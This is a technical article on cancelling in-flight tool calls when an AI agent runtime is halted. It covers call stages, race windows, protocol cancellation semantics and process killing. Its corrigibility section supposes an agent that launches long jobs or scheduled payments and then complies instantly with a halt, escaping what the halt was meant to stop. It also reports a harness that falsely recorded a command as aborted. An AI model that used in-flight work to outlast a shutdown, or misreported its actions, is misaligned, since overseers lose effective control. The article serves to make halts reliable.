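# Cancellation of in-flight tool calls in AI agent runtimes

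## The stages of a tool call and the ways to end one

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program, called the agent runtime or harness, that carries out the actions the model requests. The model produces only text. When a task needs a shell command, a database query, a payment or an email, the model writes a structured request, or tool call, and the runtime runs the operation and passes the result back. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) states that the runtime builds each request to the model, runs the tools, determines which actions the model may take without a person's approval, stores the conversation and recovers from failures.

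Tool calls can take anywhere from milliseconds for reading a file to hours for a large data job, so an operator may order the agent to stop while some are in flight. A call is in flight from when the runtime sends it until the runtime receives its final outcome. After a stop, an in-flight call may still finish, or it may fail, be sent again, or take effect much later. Which of these happens depends largely on how far the call had got.

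### From the model's request to the response

Suppose an agent that bills a small firm's customers needs to email one of them an invoice for €1,200. The model's output names a tool, such as send_email, and supplies the address, the text and the file to attach. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits the request, and other code acts on it. The request also carries an identifier, which OpenAI's *Function calling* describes as linking the eventual result to the call. At this stage the invoice is *requested* and exists only as text.

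The runtime now has to decide whether to run the call. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that answers each proposed call with allow, prompt or deny. A call that gets "prompt" is *awaiting approval* until a person responds. In one of the paper's examples, which is similar to the invoice, a support agent may look up a customer and draft a reply freely, but the tool that sends the reply has to pass its own policy because sending affects the outside world.

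An approved call may still have to wait. A model can request several calls in one reply, and Agentao can run independent calls in parallel but runs calls to the same tool one at a time. If the model requested ten calls to an invoice tool, nine could be *queued* while the first ran.

Dispatch is the moment a call leaves the runtime for the process or server that will carry it out. Some tools are programs on the same machine, and many others are reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application, here the agent runtime, that runs a separate client for each server it uses. The client exchanges messages with the server, which may be a local process or a remote service. The server offers the tools and handles whatever lies behind them. The firm's runtime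 gives the invoice to a client, which sends it to a tool server. The call is *received* when the tool server has it, which on a slow network is noticeably later than when it was *dispatched*.

The tool server then starts *executing*. It checks the address, attaches the file and submits the message to the company that sends the firm's email. When that company accepts the message for sending, the call is *committed*. After this commit point, the call's effect exists and cancelling the call no longer prevents it. The invoice may still wait in a mail queue for some minutes before the customer sees it, but the tool call has no further part in its delivery. The email company's response goes back through the tool server and the client to the runtime, which adds it to the conversation. This is the call's last stage, *response returned*.

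| Stage | Where the invoice is | What could still keep it from going out |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | In the text of the model's reply | The runtime discards the request |
| Awaiting approval | In a question on someone's screen | The person refuses, or the runtime withdraws the question |
| Queued | In the runtime's own list | The runtime deletes the entry |
| Dispatched | In a message on its way to the tool server | A cancellation request arrives before the work starts |
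| Received | At the tool server, untouched | The tool server drops it |
| Executing | In running code on the tool server | The code notices a cancellation request, or something kills it, before it submits the message |
| Committed | In the email company's outgoing queue | Nothing done to this call; at best a separate request to the email company |
| Response returned | In the queue or already with the customer, with a result in the runtime | The same |

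In the first three rows, the runtime holds the call and can drop it on its own. After dispatch, it depends on other programs to act quickly enough. Even the early rows require some care. Joshi lists a corner case in which an approval prompt stays on screen after a stop, so a late click on "Allow" runs the step.

Some tools respond before the commit instead of after it. A reporting service, for example, may reply at once with a job number and do the work overnight. A runtime that treats this first reply as the outcome will record the call as finished before the work is done.

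A call also passes through several hops on its way to the program that runs it, and any of them can change it without notice. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 shell calls from production sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They found that its Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. Someone trying to stop an agent therefore can't assume that the call in the model's transcript is the one now executing. Tracing helps. The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) standardized the names of the fields that carry trace information, so that one trace can follow a call from the host application through the client and the tool server to whatever the tool server calls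 next. The trace can only include parties that record their part and share it, and an outside email company may well do neither.

### Five events that people call stopping

"The agent has stopped" can mean that the model has stopped producing output, that the runtime sends no new calls, that the caller has stopped waiting, that the work has ended, or that someone has undone its effect. These events can happen seconds or hours apart.

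In the invoice example, the model's reply ends at 14:00:00 and the runtime dispatches the call one second later. At 14:00:03 the operator orders a stop, and the runtime sends nothing after that. At 14:00:04 the client stops waiting for the tool server's answer. At 14:00:06 the tool server, which was still preparing the attachment, submits the message, and the email company accepts it. The agent had stopped in three senses by 14:00:04, but the invoice went out two seconds later. An effect that occurs after the stop, from a call requested before it, is called a late effect.

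The end of the model's output is the weakest of these signs. In the loop that Anthropic documents for tools run by the customer's own application, the model ends its reply with a stop reason of "tool_use" before the application runs the tool. So while the tool server works on the invoice, there is no model output left to interrupt. But some runtimes start simple reads before the reply is complete, as Joshi describes, and Anthropic runs tools such as web search on its own servers, where model output and tool runs alternate within a single request. Neither exception affects a tool that sends email from the firm's side.

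Blocking new calls achieves more. It keeps the second invoice from going out, and the nine in the queue. Joshi states the rule as an invariant (after the runtime accepts a stop, no tool starts and no new request goes to the model) and reports that it held in tests of Crewroom, the author's own desktop harness. A runtime that checks for a stop only once per step can let one more tool start, but checking before every tool start and every model request prevents this. The block applies only at dispatch, so a call that has already been dispatched continues.

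A sender that gives up waiting for a reply may not know whether its request succeeded, a problem that email had long before AI agents. Under SMTP, the protocol mail servers use to pass messages to one another, the sender transmits a message and waits for the receiver to answer "250 OK". Klensin (2008), in *RFC 5321*, the standard for the protocol, sets the time limit for this wait at ten minutes. In *Processing after the end of DATA* (2010), a post to the mailing list on the standard, an engineer recalled from work at the email-filtering firm Postini that most senders gave up much sooner, commonly after five minutes and sometimes after as little as 30 seconds. This is one person's old recollection, but a receiver can still accept a message just as the sender hangs up. The message then goes on to its addressee, while the sender has no record of success. Lettermint's *Send email*, the documentation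 of a present-day email service, includes a network timeout on an email that did go out among its common scenarios.

In a chain of programs, each one calls the next, and any caller can stop waiting for a response. The runtime may stop waiting for the client, or the tool server for the email company. The work may still continue on another machine, and the caller often cannot directly see whether it has ended.

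Work has ended when no process, job or queued item that will act further remains on the executing side. It may have been cut short or run to completion, and someone who only checks later whether a process is still alive can't tell which. Joshi reports an example from the one-shot mode of Crewroom, in which the program runs a single task and exits. In all three runs, a person pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command and the result "aborted before completion" appeared at once, but the command ran on and finished its side effect, and the program exited with the code for success after about 30 seconds. A time limit failed in the same way. The harness reported a command with a 3-second limit as timed out, but the command kept running, completed its side effect and held up the agent's turn for 45 seconds. These results show that a runtime can report a command as aborted when it goes on to succeed,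 but they come from a builder's tests of one program in one mode, so they are little evidence of how common the fault is.

Undoing work is different from ending it, because ending it leaves in place whatever has already been done. If a batch of forty emailed invoices stops after the fifteenth, fifteen customers have invoices, and the firm can't unsend those emails. It can send a correction or issue a credit note. This is compensation, a new action that offsets an effect already committed. Compensation normally takes another tool call, which a halted agent can't send, so either a person has to do it or the operator has to make an exception to the order to stop.

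### Halts, cancellation requests, timeouts and retries

A *halt* is an operator's order that the whole agent stop acting. It covers the model, the queue and every call in flight.

A *cancellation request* is narrower. It is a message that asks the executing side to stop one call, and sending it does not show that the call has stopped. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), for instance, a server may ignore the message if it has already finished the work or cannot cancel it. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, uses different names for the two levels. Its notice declaring request-level cancellation stable (Agent Client Protocol, 2026) keeps session/cancel as a separate mechanism for cases that need richer meaning. A halt usually requires many cancellation requests, one for each open call that accepts them.

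A *timeout* is a time limit after which the caller stops waiting, whether or not the work has stopped. MCP recommends that the sender both cancel the request and stop waiting when the limit passes. Doing both is sensible because the request isn't cancelled just because the sender stops waiting.

A *retry* is a further attempt at an operation whose earlier attempt failed or went unanswered. The receiver may mistake it for a new operation. When an MCP server replies to a call by asking for more input, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires the client to repeat the call under a different request ID. The operation therefore needs a separate identifier, since the request ID identifies only one attempt.

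An *idempotency key* is an identifier that the sender attaches to every attempt at one operation, so that the receiver carries the operation out at most once. *Engineering Idempotency Keys*, from the email provider Resend, explains that this works there if the repeat has the same key and content and arrives within 24 hours. The messaging company Bird advises customers to generate one key per logical operation and reuse it for each attempt. Such a key can prevent a second copy of the invoice from being sent, but not the first.

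### The bearing on corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI system's openness to correction and shutdown. Discussion of it tends to centre on whether the model would accept a stop order or try to get round it. But the operator wants the agent's effects on the world to stop, and a call already in flight can still take effect after the model obeys, as when the billing agent obeyed completely at 14:00:03 and the customer still got the invoice.

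An observer may wrongly take the model's compliance as proof that nothing more will happen, or see an email leave after the halt and wrongly conclude that the model resisted. The second mistake may be easier to make from an agent's own records. Yang and colleagues found that judgements based on the agent's trajectory, the record of its steps, attributed 95.1% of production failures to the model, although the delivery path had caused more than half of them. Those failures came from altered calls, not halts, but someone investigating a late effect with only the trajectory is in much the same position.

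Cancelling a call also affects what the model later learns about it. In Joshi's Ctrl-C runs the recorded result was false, so Joshi counts that mode as failing the rule that a model should later be told only the truth about a stop. Suppose the billing agent has already sent an invoice when it gets a similar result, "aborted before completion", and the operator then resumes it. A cooperative model has every reason to send the invoice again, so the customer receives two even though nobody has disobeyed an instruction.

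Handling open tool calls is a distributed systems problem, but it seems relevant to corrigibility when shutdown serves as a safety measure. A test of the model's dispositions alone could reasonably exclude delays caused by slow mail servers. As a safety measure, though, shutdown also has to deal with work the agent has already started. An agent could start a long job or schedule a batch of payments, then comply at once when the halt comes. If we scored only what the model did after the order, this agent would get the same full marks as one with nothing in flight. Telling them apart requires a record of every call that was open at the halt and a rule for which of those calls count as stopped.

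## What a caller can know after asking for a stop

The runtime's record of its open calls is always slightly out of date because updates from the tool server take time to arrive. Cancellation requests also take time to reach the server, so the runtime can try to cancel a call that it still lists as open but that has already taken effect.

### The race between cancellation and completion

Suppose a message takes 50 ms to travel in either direction between the runtime and the tool server, and the server commits 200 ms after it receives a request. If the runtime sends the request at 0 ms, the server receives it at 50 ms and commits at 250 ms, and the response reaches the runtime at 300 ms.

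A cancellation request sent at 180 ms arrives at 230 ms, 20 ms before the commit, so it can work if the server's code acts on it quickly enough. One sent at 210 ms arrives 10 ms too late. The runtime can't distinguish these cases when it sends the request, because the call appears open at both times. The table assumes that the tool server acts on a cancellation request at once and reports back.

| Cancellation sent | Cancellation arrives | State of the call on arrival | When the runtime learns the outcome |
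|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 150 ms | Executing, 100 ms before the commit | 200 ms, from a report that the work stopped |
| 180 ms | 230 ms | Executing, 20 ms before the commit | 280 ms, from a report that the work stopped |
| 210 ms | 260 ms | Committed 10 ms earlier | 300 ms, from the ordinary response |
| 290 ms | 340 ms | Committed 90 ms earlier | 300 ms, from the ordinary response |

Any cancellation sent between 200 and 300 ms is too late, although the runtime still lists the call as open. In general, suppose the commit happens at time C, and messages take time a to reach the tool server and time b to return. A cancellation sent at time s arrives at s + a, so it can work only if s is earlier than C − a. The response arrives at C + b. The blind window therefore runs from C − a to C + b. Its length is a + b, which is one round trip, regardless of how long the work takes.

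Real windows are somewhat longer because they also include any time the server takes to act on a cancellation or to send its response after the commit. A tool that checks for cancellation only every two seconds can lengthen the window by as much as two seconds.

The longer the work takes, the less likely a halt is to fall in the blind window. If the tool server takes time w from receipt to commit, the call is open at the runtime for w + a + b. A halt at a random moment in that period falls in the blind window with probability (a + b)/(w + a + b), which is one third in the example. On the same link, the probability is about 1% for a ten-second job and about 95% for a database write that takes 5 ms. Quick writes to distant services are therefore nearly impossible to cancel once dispatched, and the only dependable way to stop one is not to dispatch it.

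### What silence may mean

In the timeline above, the response always arrives. If the runtime has instead received nothing about an invoice after one second, at least four sequences of events would explain this.

| What happened | Has the invoice gone out? | What a cancellation sent now could do |
|---|---|---|
| The network lost the request | No, and it won't unless something resends it | Nothing, since there is no work to stop |
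| The network delayed the request | Not yet | Prevent the work, if the server remembers a cancellation that arrives before its target |
| The tool server is still working | Not yet | Stop the work, if it arrives before the commit |
| The tool server committed and the network lost the response | Yes | Nothing |

A server that normally answers in 300 ms is probably not still working after a minute. But waiting longer does little to show whether the request or the response was lost, and these have opposite results for the customer.

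A delayed request can also arrive after its own cancellation if the two travel on separate connections. A server that finds no matching request may discard the cancellation, then run the request when it arrives. *Making cancellations safe*, a proposal on the PostgreSQL database developers' mailing list, would have the server keep the early cancellation and apply it when the request arrives.

Some runtimes cancel by closing the connection. This works well for the model's own output. According to tianpan.co's *The downstream API that kept writing after the user cancelled the conversation* (2026), the model provider detects the closed connection within a few hundred milliseconds and stops generating text. For a service that takes payments or sends email, the result depends on how the service's code handles the closure. The service may abort before its commit point, but the caller can't assume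 that it did. Closing the connection also prevents the caller from receiving the response, so a call that was about to report success may end with an unknown outcome.

### The Two Generals argument

A thought experiment that the computer scientist Jim Gray formalized in 1978 shows how much of the doubt more messages can remove. In the version in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

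General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. It arrives, but A doesn't know that, so A can't yet attack. General B therefore sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. A now knows that B has the plan, but B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement got through, and B knows that A won't attack without it. B therefore needs A to acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A won't know whether that message arrived, and A will know that B won't attack without it.

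So far this shows only that one particular exchange never finishes. Halpern and Moses rule out every other protocol by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack:

1. If no message arrives, B doesn't know of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible.
2. Assume that k delivered messages are never enough, and suppose for the sake of argument that k + 1 are.
3. Whoever sends the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
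4. Since the generals only ever attack together, the intended receiver must attack too, even if the last message is lost.
5. The last message therefore made no difference, and k messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption.

No number of messages is enough for the two generals to coordinate an attack, even if every message arrives. *Common knowledge revisited* states that under any correct protocol for this problem, neither general ever attacks.

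The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that communication can't produce common knowledge when delivery isn't guaranteed. A runtime and a tool server on a lossy link are in the same position, so no protocol can guarantee them common knowledge that a call has stopped.

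But stopping a call requires much less than a joint attack does. The operator needs to know that work on the invoice has ended, but the tool server doesn't need confirmation that the operator knows, because the work stays ended either way. The theorem allows the operator to learn this from a single truthful report from the tool server. However, no protocol can guarantee that the report will arrive, since the link may lose every message.

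The reply to a cancellation request usually arrives. If the link loses each message with probability 1%, independently of the others, the request and its reply both get through 98% of the time, and three attempts in a row all fail about 8 times in a million. Real outages tend to last, so successive losses aren't independent and the true failure rate will be higher. Repeating the request helps only if the tool server answers a repeated cancellation with the state of the call.

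A randomized version of the generals' problem allows a small chance of disagreement. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) analyses a known algorithm for it that runs for a fixed number of rounds, R. One party picks a random number from 1 to R and includes it in its messages. Each party tracks how many levels of knowledge it has reached, and attacks only if it has received the number and its level is at least as high. The parties disagree only if one party's level reaches the number and the other's does not, which has probability at most 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no protocol has a better worst case against an adversary who chooses which messages to lose without seeing the random number, improving an earlier bound of 1/(R + 1). Keeping the risk to 1% therefore takes 100 rounds, or five seconds at 50 ms a round. That delay may be acceptable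 when two machines must act together, but a halt seldom requires that.

### Four levels of knowledge about a cancelled call

The knowledge a halt requires comes in four levels, and a status such as "cancelled" on an operator's screen could refer to any of them.

*Cancellation sent* means only that the runtime sent the message, which the tool server may never have received. Neon's *Ctrl-C in psql gives me the heebie jeebies* describes how psql, PostgreSQL's command-line client, reports the request separately from the cancellation itself. When a user presses Ctrl-C during a query, psql first prints "Cancel request sent" and shortly afterwards shows an error confirming that the server has cancelled the statement.

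*Cancellation acknowledged* means that the tool server has replied that it received or accepted the cancellation request, but the work may still be running. The Tor Project, which makes anonymity software, has an issue tracker entry, *RPC*, about whether its cancel() function should be allowed to return before the original request is cancelled. If so, its return is at most an acknowledgement; otherwise, it confirms that the request has been cancelled. A caller can't tell from the function's name which design it uses.

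*Termination confirmed* means there is evidence from the executing side that the work has ended and will have no further effect. That evidence doesn't necessarily show whether the invoice was sent before the work ended.

*Outcome known* means that the runtime has received confirmation that the effect did or did not occur. For an email, this might be a message ID from the email service, or an error that the service returns only when it has sent nothing.

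A call needn't pass through these grades in order. If the runtime sends the cancellation at 210 ms and the ordinary response arrives at 300 ms, the runtime goes straight from "sent" to "outcome known", perhaps without ever receiving an acknowledgement. A tool server may also report that the invoice went out while it is still filing a copy, so the caller knows the main outcome before the work has ended. The operator needs confirmed termination to be sure that nothing more will happen, and needs the outcome to decide whether anything requires repair.

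### What PostgreSQL, gRPC and HTTP/2 guarantee

Agents' tools often rest on older protocols with cancellation rules of their own, and agent protocols such as MCP add further rules on top.

To cancel a query in PostgreSQL, the client opens a second connection and sends a cancel request with the process number and secret key of the session running the query. The server processes the request and closes that connection, but for security reasons it sends no direct reply. According to the documentation, the client therefore "has no direct way to tell whether a cancel request has succeeded". It has to keep waiting on the original connection for either an error, if the cancellation took effect, or the query's normal result. That later response is good evidence of whether the cancellation worked. For a single statement outside a larger transaction, an error normally means that the database has rolled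 the change back, so the client learns both that the statement has stopped and that its change was undone.

The second connection lengthens the blind window because opening an ordinary network connection takes a round trip before any data can flow. In the timeline, if the runtime decides to cancel at 180 ms, the request would reach PostgreSQL at 330 ms instead of 230 ms, well after the commit. To cancel in time, the runtime must decide by 100 ms instead of 200 ms, which doubles the blind window to 200 ms. Encryption can add more round trips.

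A late cancel request can also interrupt the wrong query. According to a message in the developers' thread *Add non-blocking version of PQcancel*, a cancel request applies to whatever is running on the session when it arrives. Suppose the runtime decides to cancel a query at 210 ms, gets the response to that query at 300 ms and immediately sends another on the same session. The new query arrives at 350 ms and the cancel request at 360 ms, so the request interrupts the new query. A halted agent sends no new queries, but another program that shares its database sessions may well send one.

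In PostgreSQL, disconnecting is a poor substitute for sending a cancel request. If a client disconnects during a query that changes data, the server will probably finish the query before it detects the disconnection, and it may commit the result if the query is outside a transaction block.

gRPC, a framework for calling functions on remote servers, gives a weaker assurance than its overview suggests. gRPC's *Core concepts, architecture and lifecycle* states that a cancellation ends the call immediately so that no further work is done. But gRPC's cancellation guide explains that the library generally can't interrupt the server's own code, which has to check from time to time whether the client has cancelled and then stop itself. If that code has called other servers in turn, those calls need cancelling too. The Java, Go and C++ libraries do this automatically, while in some other languages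 it is left to whoever writes the server. The guide's description is the safer one to plan around. Cancelling doesn't roll back changes that the server has already made, either.

Unlike PostgreSQL's error, the error that a gRPC client sees after cancelling comes from the client's own library, so it shows only that the client has cancelled. According to the overview, the client and server determine independently whether a call succeeded, and they may reach different conclusions, for example when the server finishes its work but its response misses the client's deadline. A runtime therefore can't treat a gRPC cancellation error as proof that the server has stopped working on the call.

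HTTP/2, a version of the protocol that web clients and servers use, lets a server guarantee that it never processed a request, which neither of the others does. It carries many requests over one connection, each on its own stream. According to *HTTP/2* (Thomson and Benfield, 2022), a client that no longer wants a response can reset the stream with the code CANCEL, but this gives it no information about what the server has done. A server can reset a stream with the code REFUSED_STREAM, which means that it closed the stream before any application processing took place, and it may use this code only if it can guarantee that.

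The designers distinguished refused requests from cancelled ones so that clients would know when they could safely resend a request. Roberto Peon, quoted in Thomson (2013), explained that a browser could automatically resend a refused request, even one that isn't safe to repeat, but would have to ask for confirmation before resending a cancelled one. During a halt, the runtime doesn't want to resend the call, but it can use a refusal to identify a call that needs no repair. The standard permits HTTP libraries to resend refused requests automatically, so the runtime has to make sure that its library doesn't.

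The other signal, GOAWAY, covers a whole connection. A server that is shutting down sends the number of the last stream it processed or might still process, which guarantees that it won't act on any higher-numbered stream. Suppose the runtime sent ten invoices on the odd-numbered streams from 1 to 19, and the server's GOAWAY gives 11 as the last stream. The four invoices on streams 13 to 19 didn't go out through that connection. The six on streams 1 to 11 may have gone out or may still go out.

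The server also can't tell which requests are still on their way, since the client may send more before the shutdown notice arrives. The standard therefore lets the server first send a GOAWAY with the highest possible stream number, wait at least one round trip for those requests to arrive, and then send another GOAWAY with the real number. If the connection drops without a GOAWAY, the client has to treat all ten invoices as possibly sent.

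## Stopping calls that run on the agent's own machine

When a tool runs on the same computer as the runtime, the operating system can end the tool's process without cooperation from its code. The operating system also notifies a parent process when a child exits. The runtime can therefore stop a local call and confirm its termination within seconds, but only if it uses both facilities.

Suppose the billing agent runs on the firm's own computer and the operator halts it while five calls are open. One email is waiting for a person's approval, and two more calls are queued. A shell command is turning forty invoices into PDF files and has reached the thirteenth. A function is rewriting the customer list on a worker thread inside the runtime's process.

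### The order of the steps

1. Set a stop flag and refuse every new dispatch and every new request to the model.
2. Withdraw the open approval request, so that a later click on "Allow" does nothing.
3. Drop the queued calls, including any retry that is waiting for its timer.
4. Signal the running code to stop.
5. Wait for a stated grace period.
6. Kill whatever is still running.
7. Confirm that it has exited.
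8. Record a true result for each of the five calls.

The first three steps take almost no time, because those calls exist only inside the runtime. They come first because signals have side effects. If the runtime signalled the PDF command before setting the flag, the command would exit and return an error to the model, which might well issue a new one. The exit would also free a place for the next call in the queue.

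A runtime typically works in steps, each consisting of one request to the model and the tool runs that follow it. Suppose the model requests three two-second commands in one reply, the runtime runs them in turn, and the halt comes one second after the first command starts. If the runtime checks the flag only between steps, the second and third commands still run, and the third finishes five seconds after the halt. If the runtime checks the flag before starting each tool, neither of them runs.

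A halt can still arrive in the short gap between checking the flag and starting the tool. To close the gap, the runtime can hold one lock while it checks the flag, adds the call to its list of running calls and starts the process, and take the same lock to set the flag. The halt then comes either before the check, so nothing starts, or after the call is on the list, so step 4 reaches it. Some runtimes run a hook, a program the operator has configured, before each tool. A hook can take seconds, so the flag check belongs after it.

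A single test can easily miss races like these. Joshi tested stops at each phase of a turn and repeated the cases with a slow hook or an open approval request thirty times. The tests count requests by sequence number because timestamps can't order two events in the same millisecond. One stop test still failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause, so a race may remain in that harness.

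Step 4 needs a complete list of what is running, and the conversation can't be relied on to provide it. A runtime that starts simple reads early may discard the reply that requested them, for example because the connection dropped. One corner case Joshi lists is a command from such a reply that keeps running under an identifier the model never received.

Background commands are also easy to overlook when halting an agent. A runtime can move a slow command to the background when it passes its time limit, so that the agent can continue. According to Joshi, pressing Stop should end the current turn's processes but leave earlier background work running, which is reasonable for a Stop button in a chat window. A halt covers the whole agent, so it also has to end the background work and any helper agents that the first agent started.

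### Asking the code to stop

Cooperative cancellation works only if the running code checks for the request and exits. The runtime usually signals the request through a cancellation token, a shared object that it marks as cancelled and the tool checks from time to time. The Model Context Protocol's Ruby software development kit (SDK), which developers use to write tool servers, passes a token to each tool that accepts one. The tool can either check the token and leave its loop or call a function that raises an error after a cancellation. The SDK never forcibly terminates tool code, so a tool that doesn't check the token runs to its end.

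The natural place to check for cancellation is between self-contained pieces of work. If the PDF tool checks once per invoice, it leaves only whole files when it stops. Checking halfway through a file would let it stop a little sooner, but it would then have a partial file to clean up.

When a tool in the Ruby SDK detects the cancellation and returns, the server drops its response. The runtime therefore doesn't receive the number of invoices the tool finished, or even confirmation that it stopped. A tool that works through a batch should keep its own record of progress, which the runtime can read after the tool stops.

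The SDK is also limited with local servers, which often exchange messages with the runtime over standard input and output. The SDK is single-threaded on that channel, so a cancellation can't interrupt a tool that is waiting for a reply to its own request, such as a question for the model. The tool can detect the cancellation only after the wait ends. Over HTTP, the SDK interrupts such waits automatically.

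During a halt, the runtime can avoid both limitations by killing a tool server that it started. This ends every call on that server, so it is acceptable when all of them must stop, but a poor way to cancel just one.

Agentao, the runtime that Jin and colleagues describe, also relies on tools to cooperate. It passes cancellation tokens to the tools that support them and writes a closing event for each cancelled call, so every call that starts in the log also ends there. If a tool doesn't support tokens, the closing event shows only that the runtime has finished with the call, and the tool may still be running. The paper has no quantitative evaluation, so it doesn't show how quickly Agentao's tools stop.

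| | How a running tool learns of the cancellation | What the cancelled call leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol's Ruby SDK | It checks a token, if it accepts one | No response, once the tool has noticed the cancellation |
| Agentao (Jin and colleagues) | Through a token, if it supports one | A closing event in the log and an explicit result for the model |

Python's asyncio library, a common choice for runtimes that wait on several things at once, has built-in cooperative cancellation. Cancelling a task raises a CancelledError inside it the next time the task waits for something. Code that catches the error can keep running. A long calculation that never waits never gets the error, and while it runs it blocks everything else on the same event loop, possibly including the code that handles the halt.

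For this reason, programmers usually run blocking code on a worker thread and have an asyncio task await the result. Cancelling that task ends the waiting but doesn't stop the thread. Suppose rewriting the customer list takes 20 seconds and the runtime cancels the awaiting task after 5. The task ends within milliseconds, and if the runtime treats this as the end of the call, it will log the call as cancelled while the thread keeps writing for another 15 seconds. If the work is still waiting for a free thread, cancelling the task does prevent it from starting, so whether a cancellation succeeds can depend on how busy the program is.

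Python has no supported way to kill a thread from outside. Threads share memory and locks with the rest of the program, and killing one at an arbitrary moment could corrupt that memory or leave a lock held. A tool with side effects is safer in a separate process, which the operating system can kill. If the tool has to run on a thread, its code should check a cancellation token and exit when cancellation is requested. Without that check, the only sure way to end the thread is to end the runtime itself.

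### Ending a process and its children

On Linux and macOS, one program stops another by sending it a signal. SIGTERM is a request to end, and the process may clean up first or ignore it. SIGKILL ends a process without letting it run any more of its own code.

Runtimes can easily send these signals to the wrong process. To run the PDF command, a runtime usually starts a shell, which starts the program that makes the files. If the runtime kills only the shell, the PDF program gets a new parent and moves on to the next invoice. The command looks finished because the shell, the runtime's only direct child, has exited.

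A runtime can stop a shell and the programs it started by signaling their process group, a set of processes that can receive one signal together. The runtime starts the shell as the leader of a new group, for example group 4100, and programs that the shell starts normally belong to the same group. A signal to group 4100 then reaches all of them. A process can still leave by starting its own group, as background services do on purpose. Containers, which isolate a set of processes from the rest of the machine, are harder to leave this way.

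A drawback of giving each tool its own group is that Ctrl-C may not reach it. The terminal signals only the foreground group, so a tool in another group receives nothing unless the runtime passes the signal on. This could explain why the 30-second command kept running in Joshi's three Ctrl-C runs, although the paper doesn't identify a cause. No new request went to the model in any of those runs. The harness carried out step 1 but not steps 4 to 7, and it recorded something false in step 8.

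A related fault may explain why the command with a 3-second limit held up the turn for 45 seconds. A runtime normally collects a command's output through a pipe, which stays open as long as any process holds the other end. If the runtime kills only the shell, the surviving child keeps the pipe open, and a runtime that reads until the pipe closes will wait for the child to finish. This is also a guess about Joshi's case, which rests on a single run, but the fault is familiar. Killing the whole process group prevents it as long as no process has left the group.

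Killing the whole harness worked better than sending it a stop request. Joshi killed it 4 seconds into another 30-second command, and the command stopped too in all three runs. When the session resumed, the harness correctly reported to the model that the outcome was unknown and needed checking. However, killing a parent process doesn't generally kill its children on these systems, and Joshi mentions other harnesses in which a tool kept running after a crash. Even in Crewroom, processes started by tools were still running one second after the program exited in 15 of 88 one-shot runs (17%). Joshi didn't measure how long they continued.

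Joshi divides a true stop into five conditions:

- No tool starts, and no new request goes to the model, after the runtime accepts the stop.
- The runtime withdraws every open approval request.
- Helper agents stop and say who stopped them.
- The model is later told only what is true.
- The program exits with its stated code after running its closing hooks.

Crewroom's test suite supported the first three conditions, but the Ctrl-C runs showed that the last two did not hold in one-shot mode. None of the five explicitly requires the running command to have ended, although the accompanying test does look for leftover processes. A harness could therefore meet every condition as written while a command kept running, as long as it reported that command truthfully. For a halt, it seems better to add a sixth condition that all running work has ended.

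Joshi built the harness, wrote the checklist and scored these results without a second rater, and has not published the test programs.

To confirm exit in step 7, the runtime should check that no process in the group is still running, since the shell can exit before the PDF program does. It should keep checking after it sends SIGKILL, because a process waiting on a faulty disk or network drive may not die until the pending operation returns. If the deadline passes first, the runtime should report the process as still running.

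### How long to wait before killing

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on clusters of machines, combines a polite request with a forced ending. It groups containers into units called pods. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, as revised in May 2026, deleting a pod allows a grace period of 30 seconds by default, and the operator can set a different one. The sequence runs as follows:

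1. Kubernetes records the deadline and marks the pod as terminating. It also begins to take the pod out of the pool that receives regular traffic.
2. If a container defines a preStop hook, which is a command to run before shutdown, Kubernetes runs it.
3. Kubernetes sends the TERM signal to the main process in each container.
4. When the grace period expires, it sends SIGKILL to every process still running in any of the containers.
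5. It then removes the pod's record.

The grace period starts before the hook runs, so if the period is 30 seconds, a hook that takes 20 leaves the main process only 10. If the hook is still running when the period ends, Kubernetes allows one extension of 2 seconds. If the software that manages the containers on that machine restarts during the stop, the stop begins again with the full grace period, so a restart 25 seconds in could stretch the total to about 55 seconds. An agent runtime that needs a firm upper limit should save the original deadline and keep to it after a restart.

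Kubernetes also supports forced deletion, which removes the pod's record without waiting for the machine to confirm that the pod has ended. Kubernetes warns that the workload may then continue to run indefinitely. An operator who used this to halt an agent's tool quickly would see the pod disappear from the list, but the tool might still be running. Even with ordinary deletion, if a controller is keeping a set number of pods running, it will start a replacement. The operator has to stop the controller first, just as the runtime refuses new dispatches before it sends any signals.

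The main argument for a grace period is that a kill can interrupt a write. Suppose the function that rewrites the customer list empties the old file and then writes 2,000 rows, and the operator kills the runtime after 1,100. Other programs will then read what looks like a complete list of 1,100 customers. The function can avoid this by writing the new list to a temporary file and renaming it over the old one at the end. On an ordinary local disk the rename takes effect in one step, so other programs read either the old list or the new one. At worst, a kill leaves a stray temporary file.

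A kill can leave half a line at the end of a log. Crewroom ends the torn line at the next start and skips it when reading the log. Joshi believes this is sound but hasn't confirmed it with a recorded test run. A kill can also leave behind the lock file that some programs create to prevent a second copy from running. Joshi describes a one-shot run, killed just after it took its lock and before it was ready to handle signals, that left both the lock and its command behind. The lock may then stop the next run from starting, even though the program that created it no longer exists.

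A grace period also gives the tool time to do more of what the operator wanted to stop. Suppose a script emails one invoice every two seconds and ignores SIGTERM. With the 30-second default, it can send 15 more invoices before SIGKILL arrives.

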